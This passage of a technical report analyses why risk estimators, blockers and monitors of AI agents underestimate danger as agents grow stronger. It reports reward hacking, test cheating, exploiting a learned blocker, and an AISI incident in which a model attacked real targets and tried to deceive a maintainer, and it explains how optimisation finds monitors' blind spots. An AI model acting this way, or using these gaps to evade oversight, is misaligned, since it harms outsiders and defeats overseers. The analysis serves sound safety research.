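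$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(x)] = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x) f(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\, w(x) f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x) f(x)].$$

The new average is therefore a weighted average over old cases. Suppose that, for both agents in the table, 2% of runs that get past step 30 end in harm, as do 0.1% of shorter runs. The overall risk is 0.18% for the weaker agent and 1.5% for the stronger one. We can get the second figure from the weaker agent's runs by weighting each long run by 74/4.2, or about 17.6, and each shorter run by 26/95.8, or about 0.27. The weighted average is 0.042 × 17.6 × 2% + 0.958 × 0.27 × 0.1% = 1.5%.

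Uesato and colleagues' importance sampling uses the same identity to solve an easier problem. Their weights corrected for how the tester chose starting conditions, and the tester knows those probabilities exactly. Here the weights must correct for the difference between two policies.

Developers can also use the weights in training, so that the estimator fits best on the states the new policy reaches. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. As training proceeds, the language model's answers move away from the kind the reward model learned from. The paper shows that a reward model fitted to the original answers is inconsistent for the updated policy, meaning that even unlimited data from the original policy would not remove the error. Retraining the reward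 model with weights every few updates clearly improved results in summarisation and chatbot tests. To compute the weights, though, developers must know how probable each training answer was under the original policy, which they cannot know for incidents gathered from other companies' models or from users' reports.

### How the weights fail

For a whole trajectory $\tau$, the density ratio has a convenient form. The probability of a trajectory multiplies the policy's action probabilities by the probabilities with which the world responds. Both policies act in the same world, so its part cancels:

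$$\frac{P(\tau \mid \pi')}{P(\tau \mid \pi)} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A tester can therefore compute the weight without a model of the world. But the ratios multiply, so if the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a run of 100 steps, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. This weight equals the last ratio in the table because 0.99/0.9 = 1.1.

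With such weights, a few cases decide the whole estimate. The effective sample size measures this. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight dwarfs the others. In the 30-step example, 1,000 runs of the weaker agent have an effective sample size of about 77. Even that overstates how much they reveal about the risk, which lies mostly in the 42 long runs, of which fewer than one on average ends in harm. In about 43% of such data sets, no long run ends in harm, and the weighted estimate is about 0.03%. One harmful long run raises it to about 1.8%. The method is right on average, but the estimate from a single data set can miss the true 1.5% by a factor of fifty.

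At 100 steps the old data are close to worthless. By the same formula, 10,000 runs of the weaker agent carry about as much information as two ordinary runs. The effective sample size computed from the data may not show this. There is a 77% chance that none of the 10,000 runs reaches step 100. In that case they all stopped earlier and have the same weight, so the computed effective sample size is 10,000. Checking the average weight does reveal the error. It should be about 1, but here it is 0.63, because the runs that would contribute the other 0.37 are absent.

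Analysts often cap the largest weights to make the estimate more stable, but this replaces one error with another. With a cap of 5 in the 30-step example, the estimated risk is about 0.45%, less than a third of the true figure. Capping makes the estimate too low whenever the cases the new policy meets more often are also more dangerous.

### Where there are no data

All of this assumes coverage, meaning that the old policy visits, even if only rarely, every state the new one visits. If the old policy never visits a state, the ratio has a zero denominator and there is no old case to weight.

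The old policy's data alone cannot show how risky the states it never visited are. Suppose two worlds have the same risks in every state the old policy visited, but every other state is harmless in the first world and ends in harm in the second. The old policy's data look the same in both worlds, so any estimator built from those data gives an unseen state the same risk estimate $\hat{p}$ in both. That estimate is off by $\hat{p}$ in the first world and by $1 - \hat{p}$ in the second, so it is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

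Now let $m$ be the share of the new policy's cases that fall in unseen states, and $r$ the average risk of the rest. The new policy's overall risk can lie anywhere between

$$(1-m)\,r \quad \text{and} \quad (1-m)\,r + m.$$

With $m$ at 10% and $r$ at 1%, the range runs from 0.9% to 10.9%. More data from the old policy can make $r$ more precise, but they don't narrow the gap of 10 points. **Without an assumption about how risk extends to unseen states, no guarantee is possible.**

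A common assumption is smoothness, which means that the risks of two cases a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Ld$ for some constant $L$. A state close to familiar ones then has a similar risk. For a robot, distance might be a difference in joint angles, but it is far less clear how to measure the distance between two coding sessions, because changing one word in a command can determine whether a database is deleted. Choosing $L$ also means making an assumption about a region without data. Uesato and colleagues relied on a different assumption, that a stronger agent fails in conditions related to those in which weaker agents failed. Conformal methods, which attach error rates to predictions, also need assumptions of this sort.

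The two-worlds argument applies to every prediction about anything new, yet people and networks generalise well much of the time. The argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a given estimate is wrong. How far calibration holds up on unfamiliar cases has to be measured.

### Measurements of calibration on unfamiliar cases

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers and tested them on pictures with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other corruption. Calibration got worse as the corruption increased, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling, which softens a network's probabilities with one constant fitted on held-out data, gave good calibration on ordinary test images but not on strongly corrupted ones. So good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. The networks were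 small by today's standards, and blur is a much simpler change than a new agent.

In the closest test for language models, Liu and colleagues scored guard models on ten different models' answers to jailbreak attempts (requests written to get round a model's refusals). The wide gap for Llama-Guard2, described earlier, was not unusual.

| Guard model | Source of its training answers | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Average |
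|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Llama models | 10.5% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 22.2% | 40.8% | 31.4% |
| WildGuard | several models | 9.2% | 37.3% | 19.8% |
| Harmbench-Mistral | several models | 3.0% | 30.1% | 18.6% |

Llama-Guard's error was lowest on answers from Llama 2, whose model family supplied its training data. Guard models trained on answers from several models had lower average errors, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the variety helped. The comparison somewhat favours the Harmbench model, because the test answers come from a set that Harmbench's developers used to validate it. WildGuard, which had no such link to the test set, did nearly as well.

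Each of the ten groups contained only 33 to 69 answers, which Liu and colleagues sorted into 15 bins, so the extreme values in the table are less reliable than the averages. The models that wrote the answers also date from around 2023.

Liu and colleagues fitted the constant for temperature scaling on a separate set of requests and applied it to all ten groups, but this helped little. It lowered a guard model's average error by at most 2.7 percentage points and raised it for one of the nine models.

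In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked a frozen estimator while the policy it judged improved. Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters that estimates the probability that a maths answer is correct, so the harm to predict is a wrong answer. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, froze it, and used its scores to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. They also automatically checked each of 25,600 training answers against reference answers, which the judge never received.

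The judge remained calibrated as the policy grew more capable. Its ECE on the new model's answers was 7.4%, and throughout training its average stated probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers, so it slightly overstated the risk of error. Over the same period, the small model's score on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed. The judge now estimated an average risk of error of 72%, but 83% of the answers were wrong. The ranking suffered less, with the AUC falling from 0.956 to 0.89. Harder problems therefore did more damage than a better policy did, and they turned an overly cautious estimate into an overly optimistic one. This matters for stronger agents because people tend to give them harder work.

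The judge's calibration also carried over unevenly to other subjects. Before any correction, 94% of the answers it rated above 90% were right on a broad test of academic knowledge, but only 74% were right on a programming test. Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that a judge that reads code without running it cannot detect the rare input that makes the program fail. Refitting on 100 labelled programming answers reduced the ECE from 14.2% to 9.0%.

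Calibration also depended on how the estimator produced its number. The researchers took the same 27-billion-parameter base model and read its probabilities from the scores of the answer letters, much as guard models do. With the same labels, its ECE on the small model's answers was 14.1%, almost twice that of the purpose-built judge. The correction fitted on maths worsened the base model's calibration in all four other subjects but improved the judge's in each of them.

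FuturixAI, the company behind the paper, also built the judge, and the researchers ran each training experiment only once. The test was easy in one respect, because the judge was about fifteen times the size of the model it judged. A judge might do much worse on a policy more capable than itself.

Some researchers adapt the reward model as the policy changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trains the reward model on labelled answers from an earlier policy and unlabelled answers from the current one. On a task where the researchers could check whether the language model was right to comply or refuse, the policy learned faster and did better on a separate set of requests than it did with a fixed reward model. The method needs no new labels, but it assumes that the features that marked good answers in the old data still mark them in the new data.

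### Noticing that a state is unfamiliar

Even when an estimator is wrong about a new state, it may be possible to detect that the state is new. A novelty detector scores how far a state is from the training data. An ensemble is a group of estimators trained separately on the same task, and strong disagreement among them suggests that their estimates are unreliable.

Ensembles did best overall in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. The ensembles' calibration still declined as the images became more corrupted. Disagreement between members reveals only the errors that differ between them. If every member has learned that commands without the word "delete" are harmless, they will all rate a destructive command with another name as safe, and the ensemble will look certain.

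Novelty detectors can even rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than inputs like those they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. A detector that flags improbable images would have missed the house numbers.

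Even a perfect detector of unseen states may be of little use if nearly every run reaches one. If it flagged every run that passed step 30, it would flag 4.2% of the weaker agent's runs and 74% of the stronger agent's. At a risk of 2% per long run, 98 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. A team that can review only one run in twenty would need to rank the flagged runs by danger, using the same estimator whose numbers are in doubt.

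### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' cyber-misuse filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this setup as standard practice at the time, meant to show the most a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

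The risk estimate in this case was a human judgement. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The agent used the existing connection in a new way.

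AISI does not claim that earlier models had run in this set-up without incident, and it was still auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. In the July test, one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond the permitted scope, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models did. Even if those 44 runs had all come from a single model, the absence of violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6% at the 95% confidence level.

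Incidents with an earlier model had also happened elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests by another partner. One, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That set-up was different because the testers had told the models they were offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case, and the company found it later while collecting material for an outside reviewer. A record with no incidents may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly people have looked.

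Greater capability was only one cause of the July incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems to a lesser degree. The agent thus reached new states by pursuing routes that the testers had not foreseen, and the target changed as well, because the danger of an open connection also depended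 on what this model chose to do with it.

AISI's security monitoring, a general form of novelty detection, flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test itself. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI (2026) reports that it has since strengthened its sandboxing and monitoring. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, and evaluators must justify each decision to grant it.

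## Optimisation selects the cases in which the estimate is too low

A risk estimator's estimates can be right on average over all the plans an agent might follow and still be far too low for the plan the agent carries out. This happens whenever a low estimate makes a plan more likely to be chosen, because selection then favours plans whose risk is underestimated as well as plans that are safe. The agent doesn't need to intend any deception or even know that the estimator exists.

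### Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate

Suppose an agent compares several plans, each with a true risk of 2%. The estimator makes random errors that are independent across plans and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, or −3.89 for a risk of 2%. An error of one standard deviation turns 2% into 0.75% or 5.3%. The average estimate over all plans is about 3.1%, so someone who checked randomly chosen plans would probably conclude that the estimator is too cautious.

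The agent then carries out the plan with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten such errors averages −1.54, which lowers the log-odds to −5.43, or a stated risk of 0.44%.

| Plans compared | Lowest error, on average | Stated risk of the chosen plan | True risk | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.54 | 0.44% | 2% | 4.6 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 0.17% | 2% | 12 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 0.08% | 2% | 25 |

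The longer search has only found a larger error in the estimate, without making the plan any safer. An agent that can think of more plans, or trains for longer against the estimate, therefore makes the stated risk less accurate.

Selecting for high estimates instead produces false alarms. If a team sends a reviewer the plan with the highest estimated risk out of 100, that estimate will be about 20%, ten times the plan's true risk.

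A filter with a fixed threshold has the same weakness if the agent can try again. A rule that blocks every plan with an estimate above 0.5% would stop 92% of the plans in this example. But an agent that submits ten plans in turn gets at least one through 57% of the time, and one that submits 100 almost always does. Some safety methods include this kind of selection by design. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, for example, redraws an action whenever the safety critic rejects it. People also select on estimates, for example when a developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one that looks safest.

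The figures in the table hold only if the errors are unrelated, but similar plans tend to share errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best-looking of 1,000 plans would have a stated risk of about 0.73% instead of 0.08%. The estimate therefore tends to be further below the true risk when an agent chooses among very different plans than when it chooses among many variations on a single plan.

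### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the decision may still be good, and that the mistake is to believe its estimated value. The related winner's curse affects companies that bid for contracts, because the lowest bidder has probably underestimated its costs.

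With three equally good options, the disappointment averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates' error. With 30, it averages about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, calculated it for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance is one standard deviation, people pick the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. At three standard deviations, they pick the best option 98% of the time and the disappointment almost disappears.

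Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options vary. Let $x$ be the true log-odds of harm for a plan and $\hat{x}$ the estimate. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \hat{x}] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(\hat{x} - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the true values, $\sigma_x^2$ is their variance and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. In the example above all plans are equally risky, so $\sigma_x^2$ is zero and the formula gives 2% whatever the estimator's output. If the true log-odds also had a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans would have a stated risk of about 0.06% and a true risk of about 0.35%. The choice would then have made the agent safer, but the estimate would still be nearly six times too low.

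The correction can also change which plan looks best. Suppose the estimator puts the risk at 0.5% for a familiar plan, where its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, and at 0.3% for an unfamiliar plan, where they have a standard deviation of 1.5. With the same prior, the corrected risks are 0.56% for the familiar plan and 1.1% for the unfamiliar one.

To apply the formula, developers need to know how large the errors are, but their data come from earlier policies. If a stronger agent finds plans on which the estimator makes larger errors, the correction will be too small. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use.

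### Goodhart effects

The optimizer's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for random error, as in the table above. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the kind that seems easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it.

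In extremal Goodhart, the search leads to cases unlike those where people observed the link between measure and goal. For a risk estimator, these include states it has no data on. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search becomes more powerful.

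Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the measure but not the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. If a coding agent put a deletion inside a script with a harmless name, a classifier that checks for the word "delete" would give a lower risk estimate, but the deletion would be just as risky.

Adversarial Goodhart is the only one of the four that involves anything like intent, because it requires another agent with its own goals to exploit the measure.

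The distribution of the errors determines whether further selection is useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is weak. But if very large errors are common enough, among the cases with the best scores, those that score higher do worse on the goal.

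A blind spot in the estimator can cause this. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a true risk of 50% but an estimated risk of 0.01%, and the other plans are as before. The average risk of a random plan is 2.05%, hardly higher than without the blind spot. But the plan with the lowest estimate has an average true risk of 2.5% if the agent compares 10 plans, 6.6% if it compares 100, and 32% if it compares 1,000, so more search now makes the agent much more dangerous. A tester who checked 500 random plans would have a 61% chance of missing the blind spot.

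### A blocker in Pong and Road Runner

*Trial without Error* describes a blocker that held up against this kind of search and one that failed. A person blocked every catastrophic action during about four and a half hours of slowed-down play. A network that had learned from those decisions then supervised the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action, so training favoured actions that the network let through.

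In Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. The blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agent still mastered the game. The researchers then used the same blocker on agents it had not learned from. Some had a different network design or training algorithm, and one had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker prevented all of their catastrophes too. Whether an action is catastrophic in Pong depends almost entirely on the paddle's position, so a small network could learn the rule well enough that the agents had no errors to find.

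In Road Runner, a bird collects points while a coyote chases it, and dying on the first level counted as the catastrophe. Dying at exactly the right moment earned the agent extra reward, because it could then repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare at first and stopped the usual form of this trick. After about 16 million frames, the agent found another way, moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The death rate rose to almost 0.005 per frame, the rate for an agent without oversight.

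The researchers think the blocker failed because the top of the screen looks different from everywhere else. They describe the agent's exploration as a random search for images that the network misclassifies. Once the agent found one, the extra reward led it to return. A safety test early in training would have found few deaths and would not have predicted the later failure.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the network. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so much of the weakness came from labelling mistakes. The agent still died about once in 10,000 frames.

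### Why labels cost more as the agent improves

Repairing a blocker takes new examples of catastrophes, and a better agent produces fewer of them. *Trial without Error* gives a formula for the time a person must spend labelling:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

Here $t$ is the time per frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the network needs to learn from. For Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, so labelling took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If labelling had started with an agent that good, collecting 120 catastrophes would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous labelling.

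More varied training data can make a blocker more accurate. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) collected examples with an agent that planned ahead using a learned model of its surroundings and explored more widely. The agent had to cross a small grid without falling into water. After 1,000 labelled steps, the resulting blocker caught every dangerous action in a separate test and was right 89% of the time overall, compared with 78% for a blocker trained on an ordinary agent's data. But it did not catch every dangerous action during training, when the agent it supervised still reached the water 22 times.

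### Reward models under optimisation

The best measurements of how the error grows with optimisation come from reward models. Overestimating reward corresponds to underestimating risk.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed scores they could treat as correct, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored those answers with the large one.

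They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, which is the same kind of selection as in the table of plans. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, which is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. For best-of-$n$,

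$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the true score, as judged by the large model, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. In both formulas the true score rises to a peak and then falls, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.25, for example, the true score under best-of-$n$ would peak at about 150 answers and would have lost a third of its peak value by 60,000 answers.

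The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the part of the shortfall that $\alpha$ captures to regressional Goodhart, and most of the part that $\beta$ captures to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

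A larger policy did not make the problem worse. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same $K$. The gap between the two reward models' scores was also almost the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend. Still, the result suggests that the amount of optimisation against the estimate matters more than the policy's size.

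Later work extends these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much data a reward model needs to withstand a given amount of optimisation. In their mathematical model, the true quality of the possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the data consist of $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain in true quality is then at most

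$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Optimisation beyond a $K$ of about $\ln(pM)$ brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Since $K$ is roughly $\ln n - 1$ for best-of-$n$, a system that chooses among ten times as many answers needs about ten times as much data to keep up.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score the system reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. That curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation, and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The answers came from a fixed model, so the tests did not include a policy that changes during training.

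### Do more capable agents exploit errors more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the capability of the agent itself. They trained agents in four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, a video game and insulin dosing), using nine flawed rewards in place of the true goals. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true goal, and in four of these cases the change was abrupt.

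One agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks merged into the traffic. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which left its passengers stuck. The average speed went up because the other cars never had to slow down. An estimator based on the smaller networks would have had no example of this behaviour.

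Such failures occurred even when the flawed reward and the true goal were strongly correlated. But greater capability was not always harmful. In the video game, one reward encouraged a plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, and more skilful agents still scored more points because they survived longer. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each detector they tested did little better than chance in at least one case.

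These were small networks trained for a single task. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers language models, mostly in programming, where agents can pass automated tests without doing the job properly. This is called reward hacking, and its relation to capability depends on how researchers measure it.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions. It told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed must have cheated. GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set and 54% in another. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

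The instructions also had a large effect. On a set of simpler tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the harder set, where it had cheated 54% of the time, giving it the option to stop and call for a human cut the rate to 9%. Allowing several attempts, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38%.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite relation. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests of the same features in combination. Nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, but no model closed it. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and more rounds of search often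 widened them.

The two results are compatible. *ImpossibleBench* leaves no honest way to pass, so a model's skill can only help it cheat. *SpecBench* can be passed honestly, and a stronger model is more likely to do so. Some of the gap for weaker models may also come from failing to make the features work together rather than cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites work arguing that whether an agent cheats depends on how complex the honest solution is compared with the exploit, and on how well the agent can search. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this, as harder tasks led to more reward hacking in most of the games and for most of the five recent models it tested. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on old tasks but more on the harder ones people now give it.

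Training also matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases on a benchmark for tool-using agents, while R1-Zero, a model from the same family with more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this comparison suggestive and does not infer a general effect of model size from it. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's result on policy size, the comparison points to optimisation as the cause.

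Reward hacking seems to require some minimum ability. In the training experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked its reward only 8% of the time, while larger models did so much more often. One larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, showed the best grasp of how to exploit the evaluator but hacked less than other models of its type, at 48%. The paper suggests that its safety training held it back. Greater size above the minimum doesn't eliminate reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that it persisted in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

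The evidence is thinner for more serious exploits, such as a model rewriting the code that calculates its reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to do this in fewer than 1% of cases. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour, however. According to the review, it is uncertain whether models would do the same without such artificial training.

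### What weakens the effect

A more accurate estimator makes smaller errors, so choosing the best-looking plan understates the risk by less. If the standard deviation in the example of the plans were 0.5 instead of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans would have a stated risk of 0.40%, which is five times too low instead of 25 times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same tendency in practice. As their reward models grew, $\beta$ fell steadily and the true score peaked higher. More training data also helped once a reward model had more than about 2,000 comparisons.

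Optimising against an estimate doesn't always ruin its calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge stayed calibrated while a small language model trained on its scores. The judge probably had few errors to exploit, because it was much larger than the model and a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. In Pong, too, the harm was simple enough for the blocker to learn completely.

The effect also requires the estimate to influence which behaviour is kept. If nobody uses the estimate to train the agent, block its actions or choose between models, the search does not favour actions because the estimator misjudges them. The agent can still take such actions by chance, or because they earn reward. But weak or indirect pressure is easy to overlook. For example, developers who discard any model that a monitor flags, and then train another, are selecting for models that the monitor misses.

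A second estimator that wasn't used to make the choice can reveal the error. In the example of the plans, if its errors were independent of the first estimator's, it would typically estimate the chosen plan's risk at 2%, no matter how many plans the agent had compared. But as with ensembles, this reveals only the errors that the two estimators don't share.

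## The remaining errors of stronger models are harder to recognise

When a weak language model gets a proof wrong, the text often contradicts itself or contains an arithmetic slip. An estimator trained on such proofs can do well by detecting these flaws, even if it can't follow the argument. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones tend to appear in fluent, consistent proofs, so the same estimator misses a larger share of them. This can happen even when the model hasn't been optimised against the estimator.

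### How an estimator can rely on signs of incompetence

Suppose an estimator catches 90% of the wrong solutions that contain a visible flaw and 10% of those that don't. If a share $s$ of the wrong solutions has a visible flaw, the overall catch rate is

$$c = 0.9\,s + 0.1\,(1-s).$$

The estimator catches 68% of a weaker model's wrong solutions when 73% of them have visible flaws, but only 17% of a stronger model's when 9% do. It is equally good at catching each kind of mistake in both models, so the overall catch rate falls because a smaller share of the stronger model's mistakes have visible flaws.

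The absence of visible flaws also becomes weaker evidence that a solution is right. Suppose right solutions never contain visible flaws. If the weaker model is wrong half the time, 21% of its solutions without visible flaws are wrong. If the stronger model gets harder problems, so that it is also wrong half the time, the figure rises to 48%. An estimator that had learned the 21% figure would understate the stronger model's risk by more than half.

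A novelty detector would probably not help here, because a clean but wrong solution resembles the correct solutions in the estimator's training data.

### Fifteen models check each other's work

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how the catch rate depends on the model that wrote the answer in *Variation in Verification*. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model served both as a generator, which writes solutions, and as a verifier, which checks them. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in logical and scientific reasoning. A verifier received the problem and a solution but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

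Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, which could distort the comparison. To prevent this, the researchers had every model write 64 solutions to each problem and took eight for checking, four right and four wrong where possible. They compared catch rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per generator and problem. They repeated the random choice of solutions eight times and averaged the results.

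In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Part of that gap may arise because the verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models. But catch rates fell as generators grew more capable in all three subjects and for nearly all the verifiers. The trend also held with other prompts, a much larger model and two verifiers that reason at length before answering. Verifiers accepted correct solutions at rates mostly above 70%, approaching 100% for the strongest generators.

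To find out why, Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for three surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. A smaller share of the wrong solutions from more capable generators contained such an error. This fits the explanation that the remaining errors of stronger models are harder to recognise, though GPT-4.1-mini may have overlooked subtler contradictions in those models' solutions. The study also doesn't show how much of the fall in the catch rate is due to the decline in surface errors.

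### What a lower catch rate does to the estimate

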